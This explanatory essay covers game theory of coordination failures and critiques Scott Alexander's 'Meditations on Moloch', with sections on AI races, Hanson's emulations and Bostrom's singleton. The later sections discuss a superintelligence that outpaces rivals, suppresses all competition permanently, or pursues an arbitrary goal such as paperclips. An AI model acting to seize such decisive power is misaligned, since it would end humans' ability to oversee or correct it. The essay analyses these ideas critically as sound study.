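# Moloch, AI races, and whether AI could solve human coordination problems

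## What a coordination failure is

A coordination failure is an outcome that everyone involved would trade for another achievable one, but that no one can escape by acting alone. For example, two neighbors might leave a shared meadow undrained because neither will dig without the other, or herdsmen might overgraze a common pasture. Nobody has to be stupid or malicious for this to happen. Each person does what is sensible given what the others are doing, and the result is bad for all of them. Philosophers and economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

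The essayist Scott Alexander called the pressure behind these traps "Moloch", and much of the recent interest in them comes from people who worry about artificial intelligence. An aligned AI reliably does what its owner or developer intends, which does not ensure that the outcome is good for anyone else. Superintelligence is AI far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The leading developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed by Chinese rivals. A common defense of their haste is that if one of them held back, another would build superintelligence anyway. Whether that defense holds depends on what kind of game they are playing.

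### Two players and four payoffs

The smallest version has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard letters for the payoffs. Each player gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). What kind of game this is depends on how the players rank these four payoffs.

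In a prisoner's dilemma the order from best to worst is T, R, P, S. The story behind the name concerns two robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal: a robber who confesses while the other keeps silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If neither does, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Silence counts as cooperation, because the robber's partner in the game is the other robber and not the police. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, attaches small numbers to this ranking. Each cell gives the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left:

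| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 (R) | 1 (S) |
| **Defect** | 4 (T) | 2 (P) |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by defecting as well. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperating drops from 2 to 1. Two sensible players therefore get 2 each, even though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

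The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau, in which hunters must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, and a hare runs past one of them. Here the order is R, T, P, S: a share of the stag is better than anything a hunter can get by leaving. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* reproduces a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which two hare hunters get slightly in each other's way:

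| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **Hunt hare** | 8 (T) | 7 (P) |

The same check now gives two equilibria. If both hunt the stag, a hunter who switches to hares gets 8 instead of 9, and if both hunt hares, a hunter who switches to the stag gets 0 instead of 7, so neither has a reason to switch alone in either case. If one hunts the stag and the other hunts hares, each would do better by switching alone, so these mixed outcomes do not last.

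Skyrms illustrates both games with two tired men in a rowboat who want to get back across the lake. In the prisoner's dilemma, they sit one behind the other, each with a full set of oars, and each prefers not to row whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, they sit side by side with one oar each, so a man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles. Many economists use "coordination failure" only for the second kind of game, where the players can miss a better equilibrium. The wider sense covers both games, because in both the players can get stuck with an outcome neither likes.

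### Changing the payoffs, or trusting the other player

In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence that the other player will cooperate doesn't give a player a reason to do the same, because defecting would still get them 4 and cooperating only 3. For both to cooperate, the payoffs have to change. If an authority fines every defector 2, T falls from 4 to 2 and P from 2 to 0 in Skyrms's table, and cooperating becomes the best choice whatever the other player does. If the authority fines only a player who defects against a cooperator, T falls to 2 but P stays at 2. The game is then a stag hunt (one with T and P equal), in which the players still need to trust each other.

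Repetition can partly deter defection, as a fine does. Suppose that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another with the same partner, which makes two and a half rounds on average. Skyrms compares two strategies: always defecting, and Tit for Tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Two Tit for Tat players get 3 each per round, for an average total of 7.5, and two constant defectors average 5. When the types meet, the defector gets 4 in the first round and 2 in any later one, for an average total of 7, and the Tit for Tat player averages 4. The totals 7.5, 7, 5 and 4 fall in the order R, T, P, S, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. It does so as long as the chance of another round is above one half. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, and in a population split evenly between the strategies the defectors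 win out. Skyrms (2001) therefore concludes in *The Stag Hunt* that the prospect of future dealings changes the problem of cooperation into a problem of trust without solving it.

Let p be the chance, as one of Aumann's hunters sees it, that the other will stay at his post. Going for the stag is then worth 9p on average, and going for a hare is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. The stag is the better bet only if p is above 7/8, so a hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and puts p at 1/2, goes for a hare. Game theorists call hare hunting "risk-dominant" in such a game, which means that T + P exceeds R + S. A stag hunt is therefore easier than a prisoner's dilemma, but still not easy. Skyrms found that in models where people copy whatever works and occasionally make mistakes, the population spends almost all its time hunting hares. Stag hunting did better when the hunters could learn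 whom to hunt with, because stag hunters then found one another.

Taking turns can lead to cooperation in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. If one hunter goes after the stag on the first day and the other can see it, the other has every reason to follow on the second, and the first, foreseeing this, has every reason to start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens first would gain nothing by returning the other's help the next day, so the other never offers it, and both lose their harvests.

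Talking beforehand also helps in a stag hunt, according to experiments reviewed in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*. This is not obvious, because in Aumann's version a hunter who plans to chase hares does better (8 rather than 7) if the other goes for the stag, so he has a motive to promise help whether or not he will give it. A hunter needs good grounds for believing a particular person about a particular choice. A general disposition to trust people did not strongly predict cooperation in the only study the review found that compared the two.

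The difference matters in drafting a treaty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that applies these games to AI, points out that a treaty between parties in a stag hunt strictly speaking needs no enforcement once each is sure the other will comply. The hard part is giving them that assurance, which makes it important to verify that they are doing what they promised. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even perfect verification would not prevent cheating without a penalty, because each party does better by cheating whatever the other does.

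### Many players and a shared resource

Most cases that people care about involve more than two players. Suppose ten people have $10 each and can put it into a common pot. Someone triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, whether or not they contributed. If everyone pays in, everyone leaves with $30, and if no one does, everyone keeps $10. But each $10 paid in returns only $3 to the player who paid it, so whatever the others do, a player is $7 better off keeping the money. If only one player holds out, that player leaves with $37. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, and it is the usual model for goods such as clean air and national defense, which people enjoy whether or not they paid for them.

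The best-known story of a shared resource comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. A herdsman who adds an animal to an open pasture keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin sets at nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, and so does everyone else, until the pasture fails. But a gain of 1 and a total loss of 1 would leave the group where it was. The tragedy requires a pasture so crowded that each new animal does more damage than it is worth. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking meters. People grumble about these but still vote for them, because a voluntary tax would favor those without a conscience.

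More restraint is not always better, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a pasture no one uses is not ideal either, and that the herdsmen as a group may do best with far less restraint than that. A rule that simply pushed everyone to cooperate could therefore produce too much restraint.

Large groups can face stag hunts too. Hume thought that two neighbors could easily agree to drain a meadow, since each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people could never manage it. A simple calculation supports him. With the payoffs from Skyrms's 2001 address, a share in a successful joint project is worth 4, staying out is worth 3, and joining a project that fails is worth 0, so joining makes sense only if the chance of success is above 75 percent. Someone with one partner therefore needs to be more than 75 percent sure of him, but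 someone with 999 partners needs to be more than about 99.97 percent sure of each, if they decide independently and all must take part. The required confidence is lower for projects that can succeed without everyone.

### Common knowledge

In a stag hunt, a hunter goes for the stag only if she expects her partner to go. He is in the same position, so she has to consider what he expects of her, then what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Common knowledge removes the doubts in this regress. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Everyone can know something without it being common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may believe that she is the only one who has. When one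 of them says it aloud, they learn that the others know too, though they learn nothing new about the instructor.

Strictly speaking, no number of private messages can create common knowledge. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes the old puzzle of two army divisions that will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. A general who sends his plan needs to know that it arrived, his counterpart needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on without end. A public event creates common knowledge at once, because each side sees it and sees the other seeing it.

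Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and two colleagues measured the effect for *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*. They paired people online as a butcher and a baker, who could each work alone for a small, certain profit or combine on hot dogs and buns for a larger one. Conditions favored working together, and the researchers varied only what each player knew about the other's knowledge of this. According to Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15 percent tried to cooperate when they knew about the conditions but had no idea what their partner knew. About 50 percent did so when they knew that their partner also knew, and 85 percent when a loudspeaker had announced it to both.

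People also misjudge what others believe about each other's beliefs. In one of the studies by De Freitas and colleagues, participants watched videos of two people witnessing an event, then judged whether the two held beliefs about each other's beliefs eighteen layers deep. When the pair had watched in full view of each other, 89.5 percent of participants correctly said they did, but 17.5 percent wrongly said the same when each had watched in hiding. In a stag hunt, a hunter who makes that sort of error can end up going after the stag alone.

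Communication would not help the players of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each player needs to know only his own payoffs to conclude that he should defect.

### Conflict and ignorance

Two other problems can look like coordination failure. One is ignorance of the better outcome, and the other is a real conflict of interest, in which some party does not want that outcome. Neither explains an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, which the Taipei Times (2005) retold when he won the Nobel Prize. Hockey players who were free to choose skated without helmets, yet in secret ballots they almost always favored a rule requiring them. They knew that helmets were a good idea, and they agreed about the rule. Ariely (2009), in *N.H.L and fuel-economy*, quotes the journalist James Surowiecki's explanation that going without a helmet gave a player slightly better peripheral vision and made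 him look fearless. When everyone plays bareheaded, that advantage disappears but the risk of injury remains.

If the players had simply not known about head injuries, a leaflet might have been enough. This kind of ignorance is different from uncertainty about what other people will do. Rousseau's hunters know that the stag is better, but they lack a reason to rely on each other.

To tell a coordination failure from a conflict, we can also ask whether every party would sign a binding agreement to move to the alternative if signing took no money or effort. The hockey players would sign, but players in the game called Deadlock would not, because both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If two AI developers each preferred racing each other to mutual restraint, neither trust nor verification would slow them down.

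Many real disputes fall in between. In the Battle of the Sexes, which *Moral Judgments of In-Group and Out-Group Harm* describes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers bowling and the other prefers the cinema. Both prefer either plan to an evening apart, but they can still end up apart. Parties negotiating a treaty may be in the same position, all wanting some agreement but each holding out for different terms.

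The signing test also depends only on what the players prefer. Developers in a Deadlock might be content with a race that endangers everybody else, and the public's complaint would then be about harm to outsiders. A coordination failure can also benefit outsiders. Two robbers who both confess have failed to coordinate, but the rest of the town is better off.

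## Scott Alexander's argument in "Meditations on Moloch"

In Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, Moloch is a monster made from a modern city, with ten armies for fingers and a thousand blind windows for eyes. It is named after an ancient god whose worshippers supposedly burned their own children. Many commentators interpret Ginsberg's monster as capitalism. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) uses it to explain why conditions that everyone hates can persist. In his view, nobody keeps them in place. Each person responds to incentives that the others create, and the result is something none of them chose. He gives this process a demon's name to emphasize how little it resembles an agent.

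The essay, which appeared on his blog Slate Star Codex in July 2014, mixes game theory with poetry, a vision on a rooftop in Las Vegas and a quarrel with bloggers who favored authoritarian rule. Without these, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can keep up an arrangement that all of them hate, although each behaves sensibly.
2. When competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value, those who do so displace those who don't. In the end everyone has given it up and nobody has the edge.
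3. If this went on long enough, people would lose everything they value except success in the competition.
4. It hasn't gone that far because of four restraints: spare resources, physical limits, markets and elections that reward serving people, and coordination.
5. Technology creates new things to sacrifice and weakens the restraints.
6. Without an extraordinary effort, the future therefore ends either with a superintelligence that pursues some worthless goal or with unlimited competition among minds that can copy themselves.
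7. No community can wall itself off, because competitors outside the wall will overtake it.
8. The only way out is to put a single power that shares human values in charge of everything, and a superintelligence could be that power.

Alexander works out some of these steps with examples and numbers, but others he only asserts.

### A country that everyone hates

His first example expands a passing remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a dystopia without a dictator. In it, an imaginary country has two rules. The first is that everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. The second is that if anyone breaks a rule (including this one), speaks out against it or fails to enforce it, all the other citizens must unite to kill that person. Everyone hates the system, including the leaders, but as long as people expect their neighbors to enforce the rules, each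 of them takes the shocks and helps to kill dissenters, because refusing would be fatal.

Someone with what Alexander calls a "god's-eye view" would see that the easy cure is for everyone to stop at the same time. But no one inside the country can bring that about without great danger to themselves. He applies these two viewpoints to almost every case in the essay.

He admits that the example is contrived, but it shows that such a trap is possible. If everyone stopped on the same day, nobody would have a reason to start again, so the country has two equilibria, as a stag hunt does. A public announcement that people believed could be enough to end the trap. Most of the other traps in the essay are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance alone can't solve. Alexander calls both kinds of trap Moloch and doesn't discuss the difference.

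### Fish farms and rats

In the general mechanism Alexander describes, competitors seek something he calls X, such as profit, votes, territory or survival. One competitor finds a way to get more X by sacrificing some other value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and those who refuse fall behind or die out. Once everyone has made it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but all of them are worse off because they have lost that value. Then someone finds another value to sacrifice. This is a multipolar trap, and Alexander equates it with the legend in which Moloch grants victory in war to those who burn what they love most.

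His clearest example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (reposted in 2017), which he had written some years before the essay. A thousand companies each own one fish farm on the same lake. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm, its own included, by $1. With a thousand farms polluting, nobody earns anything. Then someone invents a filter that stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If k farms go without filters, each of those farms earns 1,000 − k dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − k:

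| Farms without a filter | Profit of a farm without one | Profit of a farm with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 999 | $1 | −$299 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

At first everyone installs a filter and earns $700. Then a farmer named Steve switches his off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299, and he would gain the same amount no matter how many of the others had filters. The other 999 farms lose $1 each. Each filter switched off therefore lowers total profits by $700, and once all 1,000 are off, total profits have fallen from $700,000 to zero.

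Once 400 farms have followed him, Steve earns $600, less than he had at the start. He proposes a pact, and everyone signs except a farmer named Mike, who now collects $999 while the signers get $699. The signers then start switching their filters off again because the pact has no penalty for polluting. Steve could add one by declaring himself "King of the Lake" and threatening anyone who pollutes. With these numbers, any fine above $299 a month would be enough to deter them. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, since waste drifts across the boundaries.

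The arithmetic is sound, and it makes the fish farms a thousand-player prisoner's dilemma. It also assumes that the farmers care only about money and have no cheaper way to punish Mike. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, one of several replies to the essay, objects that even slightly unselfish people can avoid this outcome.

The essay's rat example has a similar outcome but a different mechanism. A few rats land on an island full of food, where they live at ease and compose great works of art. Each has a dozen children, and within a couple of generations there are ten thousand rats, which is all the island can feed. After that, some of every generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. If, for illustration, this sect started as 1 percent of the rats and its members left 5 percent more surviving young per generation than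 the rest, it would make up 99 percent after about 190 generations. Sects that limit their families or save nuts for later disappear in the same way, and a sect that takes up cannibalism may spread if that helps its members survive.

Art would vanish from the rats' island even if every artist loved it to the end and never considered giving it up, because the artists leave fewer descendants. The fish farmers calculate, so a fine changes what they do. A promise among the living rats would not be enough, because it would also have to bind their descendants and every new sect that might arise. Calculation and selection can also work together. Once more than 700 farms on the lake have no filter, the farms that still use one lose money, and a farmer who refuses on principle to pollute goes bankrupt.

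Alexander thinks companies face this kind of selection. Firms that attract customers survive, expand and inspire imitators, while the rest go bankrupt. A sweatshop owner and all his rivals may want to pay better wages, but whoever raises wages first must also raise prices and will lose customers to the others. How well this analogy fits depends on how quickly firms fail and whether their successors copy what made other firms successful. Alexander grants that even real evolution is less ruthless than the idealized case on the island.

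### Ten strong traps and four weaker ones

The essay lists ten traps in which competition is intense. Eight of them fit the general mechanism:

| Trap | What the competitors are after | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Fish farms | Profit | Clean water |
| Rats on an island | Survival | Art and leisure |
| Sweatshops | Customers | Decent pay and conditions |
| Two-income families | Houses near good schools | Time with children, financial security |
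| Early farming | Strength against other peoples | The easier life of hunter-gatherers |
| Arms races | Safety from neighbors | Money for health, education and roads |
| Cancer | More copies of a cell | The health of the body |
| Tax competition | Businesses that might move in | Tax revenue and regulation |

The other two are the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and the dollar auction, in which the two highest bidders both pay but only the higher one gets the dollar. Each keeps raising to avoid losing what he has already bid, so someone can end up paying $10 for a dollar. Neither trap involves ruthless competitors replacing scrupulous ones, the part of the mechanism that matters most for the rest of the argument.

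Alexander then describes four cases of weaker competition: education, science, subsidies to corporations, and the US Congress. In these cases an outside force, usually social stigma, limits the competition, so nobody falls to subsistence, but the system stays stuck at a level that people could easily improve on. A scientist who alone adopted stricter statistics would make fewer striking discoveries and confuse her colleagues, although she would gladly switch if all the others did. That makes science, as he describes it, another stag hunt. When he wrote, only 9 percent of Americans approved of Congress, but 62 percent of those who could name their own representative approved of that person. Each member gets re-elected by serving one district at the expense of the rest.

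Several of Alexander's examples would fail the test of whether all parties would sign a binding agreement to change. He thinks hardly anyone opposes ending corporate subsidies, but the corporations that receive them presumably do, so this is partly a conflict of interest. The immune system holds cancer back, and bodies made of cooperating cells exist because they did well in the competition among living things. Alexander turned this idea into a fable, *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), in which single-celled creatures bent on multiplying find that the way to do it is to join together.

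Only the strong traps support Alexander's claim that competition eventually destroys every other value. The weak ones show waste, which could go on for centuries without getting worse. But he gives no way to measure a competition's intensity apart from its results. If "sufficiently intense" just means that competitors must give up every other value, then it is true by definition that such a competition destroys those values. The argument needs evidence of how often competition gets that intense and how long it stays that way.

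### The four restraints

Alexander compares society to a river. Institutions follow incentives as water follows the terrain, whether or not anyone would have designed them that way. He gives four reasons why most people are not already at the bottom if the flow is always downhill. He considers three of them bad, and none of those three was designed to protect anybody. He considers the fourth, coordination, a good reason.

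*Excess resources.* Alexander thinks that people today live in a temporary period of abundance, like the first animals to find a dead whale on the sea floor. Those animals have more than they can eat until others arrive and multiply and the whale is gone. While resources are abundant, someone can spend a life on philosophy or music without losing everything to a more single-minded rival.

Alexander takes this idea, and the name "dream time" for the present age, from the economist Robin Hanson. In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson borrows the term from Aboriginal religion to describe an era in which rich people can hold wildly false beliefs, and values that do nothing for their survival or reproduction, and still live long and happily. Their poorer ancestors had illusions too, but these rarely did them much harm. Hanson lists modern medicine, democracy and advertising among the areas where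 delusion now flourishes. He mostly sees this slack as allowing errors that wealth makes survivable, while Alexander sees it as room for art, science, philosophy and love.

Physical limits make cruelty unprofitable beyond some point, because people who don't eat or sleep can't work. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who thought slave owners in the ancient world often paid wages and let slaves buy their freedom because this was profitable. An owner can see whether someone is picking cotton but can't as easily tell whether a skilled worker is doing his best. Human reproduction is a similar limit, since a religious movement that wants to outnumber everyone else by having more children still has to wait nine months for each baby and then raise it.

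Alexander uses the term "utility maximization" for the restraint that markets and votes place on competition. A company gets rich partly by giving customers what they want, and a politician wins partly by pleasing voters, so some competitions reward serving people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let quality drop too far, or Americans will stop buying, and it can't treat its workers too badly, or they will leave. He calls this one of civilization's greatest advances, but also a fragile one. If a new pesticide raises the yield but makes customers sick without their knowing why, the plantation has a reason to use it. If a baby boom leaves five workers for every job, wages can fall. A rare bird on the plantation's land has no protection unless customers or workers care about it.

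*Coordination.* Alexander calls the opposite of a trap a garden, where a single gardener decides what grows. A government can act as the gardener through laws and force, which are one form of agreement and enforcement. Smaller groups have other forms, as when students enforce a rule against cheating by shunning cheaters. Guilds, religions and friendships can also change incentives.

The trouble is that people run these institutions and compete for positions inside them. Officials who could end a subsidy also need campaign money. Alexander considers the old argument for monarchy, that a king who has already won every contest has nothing left to compete for and can rule for the good of the whole. But the king might be Caligula or Stalin. Alexander concludes that societies have to trade tyranny off against failures of coordination, and that the choice is hard. (A real king also has generals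 who could replace him, so he hasn't won every contest.)

### What technology does to them

A multipolar trap forms when competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something, and technology gives them new ways to do so. Before the steam engine, nobody could pollute the air to produce goods faster, and no country needed a nuclear arsenal until someone had built a bomb. Alexander therefore infers that as technology approaches infinity, the outcome of multipolar traps is "very bad".

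That inference is incomplete, because inventions also create ways to avoid sacrifices. In Alexander's lake example, the farmers earned nothing until somebody invented a filter that let them earn $700 each. His conclusion follows only if harmful opportunities outweigh helpful ones on balance, or at least do damage that later inventions can't repair. He doesn't try to show this in general, but instead examines the restraints one at a time.

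Physical limits are the easiest to overcome. Drugs could keep a slave awake and calm, a tracking device could keep him from escaping, and a robot would need neither food nor sleep. Births are the more important case. Alexander mentions Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as they can. They calculate that if 2 percent of the population had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, that group's descendants would make up half the population within three generations. But by their own account, 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull lost children at the same rate, only 1.6 of a couple's eight would stay, too few to replace their parents. A digital mind could copy itself in moments, with its convictions intact, as long as it could find hardware.

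The same copying would use up the excess resources. Hanson also gives an argument for this that doesn't depend on digital minds. Even if income doubled only once a century, a million years of growth would multiply it by about 10^3000, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Economic growth must therefore eventually slow almost to a stop, while any group that keeps having large families will go on growing until it is poor. Hanson adds the condition "unless strong central controls prevent it", and he is talking about the distant future. Alexander places the danger much sooner because digital minds could be copied quickly.

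Alexander argues that markets stop protecting people when companies no longer need them. Once a robot can do everything a person with an IQ of 80 can do, better and more cheaply, nobody has a reason to employ that person, and the same will be true at 120 and at 180. People without wages also have little to spend, so companies lose their reason to please them as customers. He allows that a few robot owners might do well, and that a "spectacular social safety net" would change the outcome. Voters would have to get one through politics, which he also expects to get worse. Competition among ideas favors those that get repeated, whether or not they are true, and research into persuasion makes it easier to win votes without serving voters. His extreme case is a ruling party that can produce unlimited charisma on demand. He supports this part of the argument with an analogy to disease and a few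 examples, but gives no evidence that propaganda has been gaining on accurate information.

Coordination is the only restraint he expects technology to strengthen in some ways. People can use the internet to find one another, start political movements and form their own communities. But he thinks coordination works only if the people coordinating have more than half of the available force and nobody has built something that makes coordination impossible. He worries that untraceable online markets do this, since no government could shut them down after, say, an accident with engineered germs. He also says a superintelligence would have more than half of the power almost by definition, so agreements among humans would be useless against it.

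Alexander gives this concession only a few lines. His examples all involve people getting in touch, and he doesn't ask whether technology could make it easier to check that others are keeping a promise or to punish them if they aren't. In his lake example, people had no trouble finding each other but lacked a reason to keep the pact.

### Two bad endings and a Gardener

Alexander sees two possible endpoints. One is the outcome that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, fears: a superintelligence devoted to something arbitrary, such as making paper clips, uses up the world and everyone in it. Alexander calls this the ultimate trap, but it doesn't follow from the mechanism he has described. It would happen because the builders failed to give the machine the right goal, and a single builder without rivals could make that mistake. Competition might make the mistake more likely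 by rushing builders, but he doesn't develop that argument.

The other ending does follow from the mechanism. Hanson has described a future economy of emulated humans, computer copies of particular people's minds. They could copy themselves and, in Alexander's version, edit themselves as they liked. One that removed its love of music would have more time to work, and would take business from those that kept theirs. Alexander fears that after art and love, competition could also eliminate consciousness, if a mind can do its job without it. This last idea comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which imagines "a Disneyland with no children", a society of economic miracles with nobody there to enjoy them.

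Two weeks before the essay, in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Alexander wrote that brutal competition between minds able to edit themselves "necessarily" strips away whatever isn't productive. He says himself that he makes assertions in that post without defending them at length, and he doesn't defend this one in the longer essay either. He would have to show that love, hobbies and consciousness make a mind less productive, when they might be part of what makes it work well. Hanson, who expects the same return to near-subsistence, thinks that people will be "basically happy" in such a world. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he conceded that he had not thought much about how hard and painful the return might be.

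Some of the bloggers Alexander answers wanted a society that would keep capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas under firm authority. He replies that such a walled garden would still face competitors outside. If they keep racing, the people inside can let themselves be overtaken, join the race, or devote more and more resources to the wall. He doesn't expect the competitors to set aside a reserve either. The rats in his island example leave no corner for artists, and he sees no reason why minds competing for matter and energy would leave humans even one galaxy. The strength of this argument depends on how much of an edge the outsiders gain and whether the garden can defend itself with few resources. He assumes that in the long run it can't.

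Alexander's remedy is to install a "Gardener" over the entire universe, one that shares human values and can stop any competition that threatens them. He draws on *Superintelligence* to explain how this could happen. Machines smarter than people could design still smarter machines, and this loop could repeat so quickly that the first to start it might end up far ahead of everyone else. It could then suppress all rivals permanently. If several entities went through the loop at the same time, he thinks, they would compete with one another and humanity would be lost. He therefore sees the speed of the process as both a danger and an opportunity, and he ends the essay with a call to help make sure that the winner is on humanity's side.

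Alexander's Gardener is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any challenge to itself. Bostrom (2006) wrote in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He argued that a good one would have the advantage of solving certain coordination problems that "may be unsolvable" for many independent powers. Alexander makes the much stronger claim that a Gardener is the only way to keep human values from being ground down, which is true only if every weaker form of coordination fails. He also takes from Bostrom, without arguing for it, the premise that one machine could get far enough ahead of its rivals to become a singleton, and he says little about how anyone would give it human values or make sure it kept them.

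## Why competition often stops short of destroying what people value

Fishermen, herders and traders have often shared a resource without a ruler and without ruining it. This is evidence against Alexander's claim that only a Gardener can keep competition from eroding human values. If he were right, people who share a resource without a ruler would nearly always ruin it, unless they were rich enough not to compete. The theory of repeated games shows how such groups can cooperate, and why cooperation gets harder as a group grows.

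### What a cheating farmer stands to lose

When Steve switched off his filter to gain $299, he assumed that the other fish farmers would not respond. Suppose instead that all thousand farmers announce that they will run their filters until someone cheats, then switch them off for good the following month. Steve would earn $999 once and nothing afterward by cheating, compared with $700 every month if he kept his filter on.

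His choice depends on how much he cares about next month compared with this one. Let δ be the weight he puts on a dollar next month, so that a dollar the month after counts for δ², and so on. The weight is below 1 because he would rather have money sooner, and because his farm may not last. With the letters for the payoffs introduced earlier, cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

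δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

On the lake, the threshold is (999 − 700)/999, or about 0.30, so cheating pays only if Steve values a dollar next month at less than 30 cents today. A farmer who values it at 99 cents would risk a future worth about $69,000 by cheating to gain $299. For Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives a threshold of one half, the same as for Tit for Tat.

The threat is believable because once everyone else pollutes, a farmer who keeps his filter on loses money. The formula doesn't include the number of farms either. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) sees no obvious reason why cooperation should be harder in larger groups, as long as everyone can observe what everyone else does. But universal pollution is also an equilibrium, as universal defection was in Skyrms's repeated game.

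### A thousand farms and hidden cheating

One polluting farm costs each neighbor $1 out of $700, which nobody would notice. Suppose the farmers can measure how many farms polluted in a given month, but not which ones, and each filter has a 1 percent chance of failing in any month. About ten filters would fail in a typical month, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 23,000. Under the unforgiving plan, the farmers would almost certainly give up on the lake after the first month.

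The farmers could tolerate some pollution and switch off their filters for good only if more than 20 farms pollute in the same month. Accidents alone would cause that about once in 55 years. But a cheater would then trigger the collapse only if exactly 20 other farms were polluting, which happens about one month in 560. For a farmer with a weight of 0.99, that risk costs a little over $100 on average, so he cheats and saves $299. A limit of 17 would deter him, but accidents would then end the pact after about six years on average.

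This difficulty is general. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study groups whose members sometimes make independent mistakes. They prove that if punishment must fall on everyone together, the patience needed to sustain cooperation grows almost exponentially with the size of the group, which makes collective punishment impractical in large groups. Penalties aimed at individuals work much better, but the information they require grows in proportion to the number of people, and a single reading of a lake's pollution provides no more information when there are a thousand farmers than when there are ten.

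Random inspection works nearly as well as any system can, according to the same paper. Suppose the farmers hire an inspector who visits ten farms at random each month and expels anyone who is cheating. A cheater has a 1 percent chance of losing a future worth $69,000. That costs him about $690 on average, more than twice what he saves by cheating.

Some people won't cooperate no matter what they stand to lose. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) finds that if the number of such people is uncertain enough, cooperation is impossible in large groups whose members deal with one another anonymously and in pairs. Splitting into smaller groups may help, but the members then lose some of the gains from trading more widely. In a related paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that cooperation can survive a few of these people only if the group can punish them more severely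 than it punishes everyone else. Otherwise, punishing them is so burdensome that sensible people would rather join them.

### Communities that govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had to solve these problems in practice. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation for generations with others that had failed. She found that the lasting arrangements tended to share eight features, which she called design principles:

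1. People know where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and users' duties are in proportion to what they take.
3. Most of those who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they either belong to the community or answer to it.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offenses.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
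7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

One of her cases is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. A rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the common summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. An official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for them. Cows are also easy to count. The pasture in Hardin's story had no such rule or official, and it was open to everyone, whereas only Törbel's citizens could use theirs.

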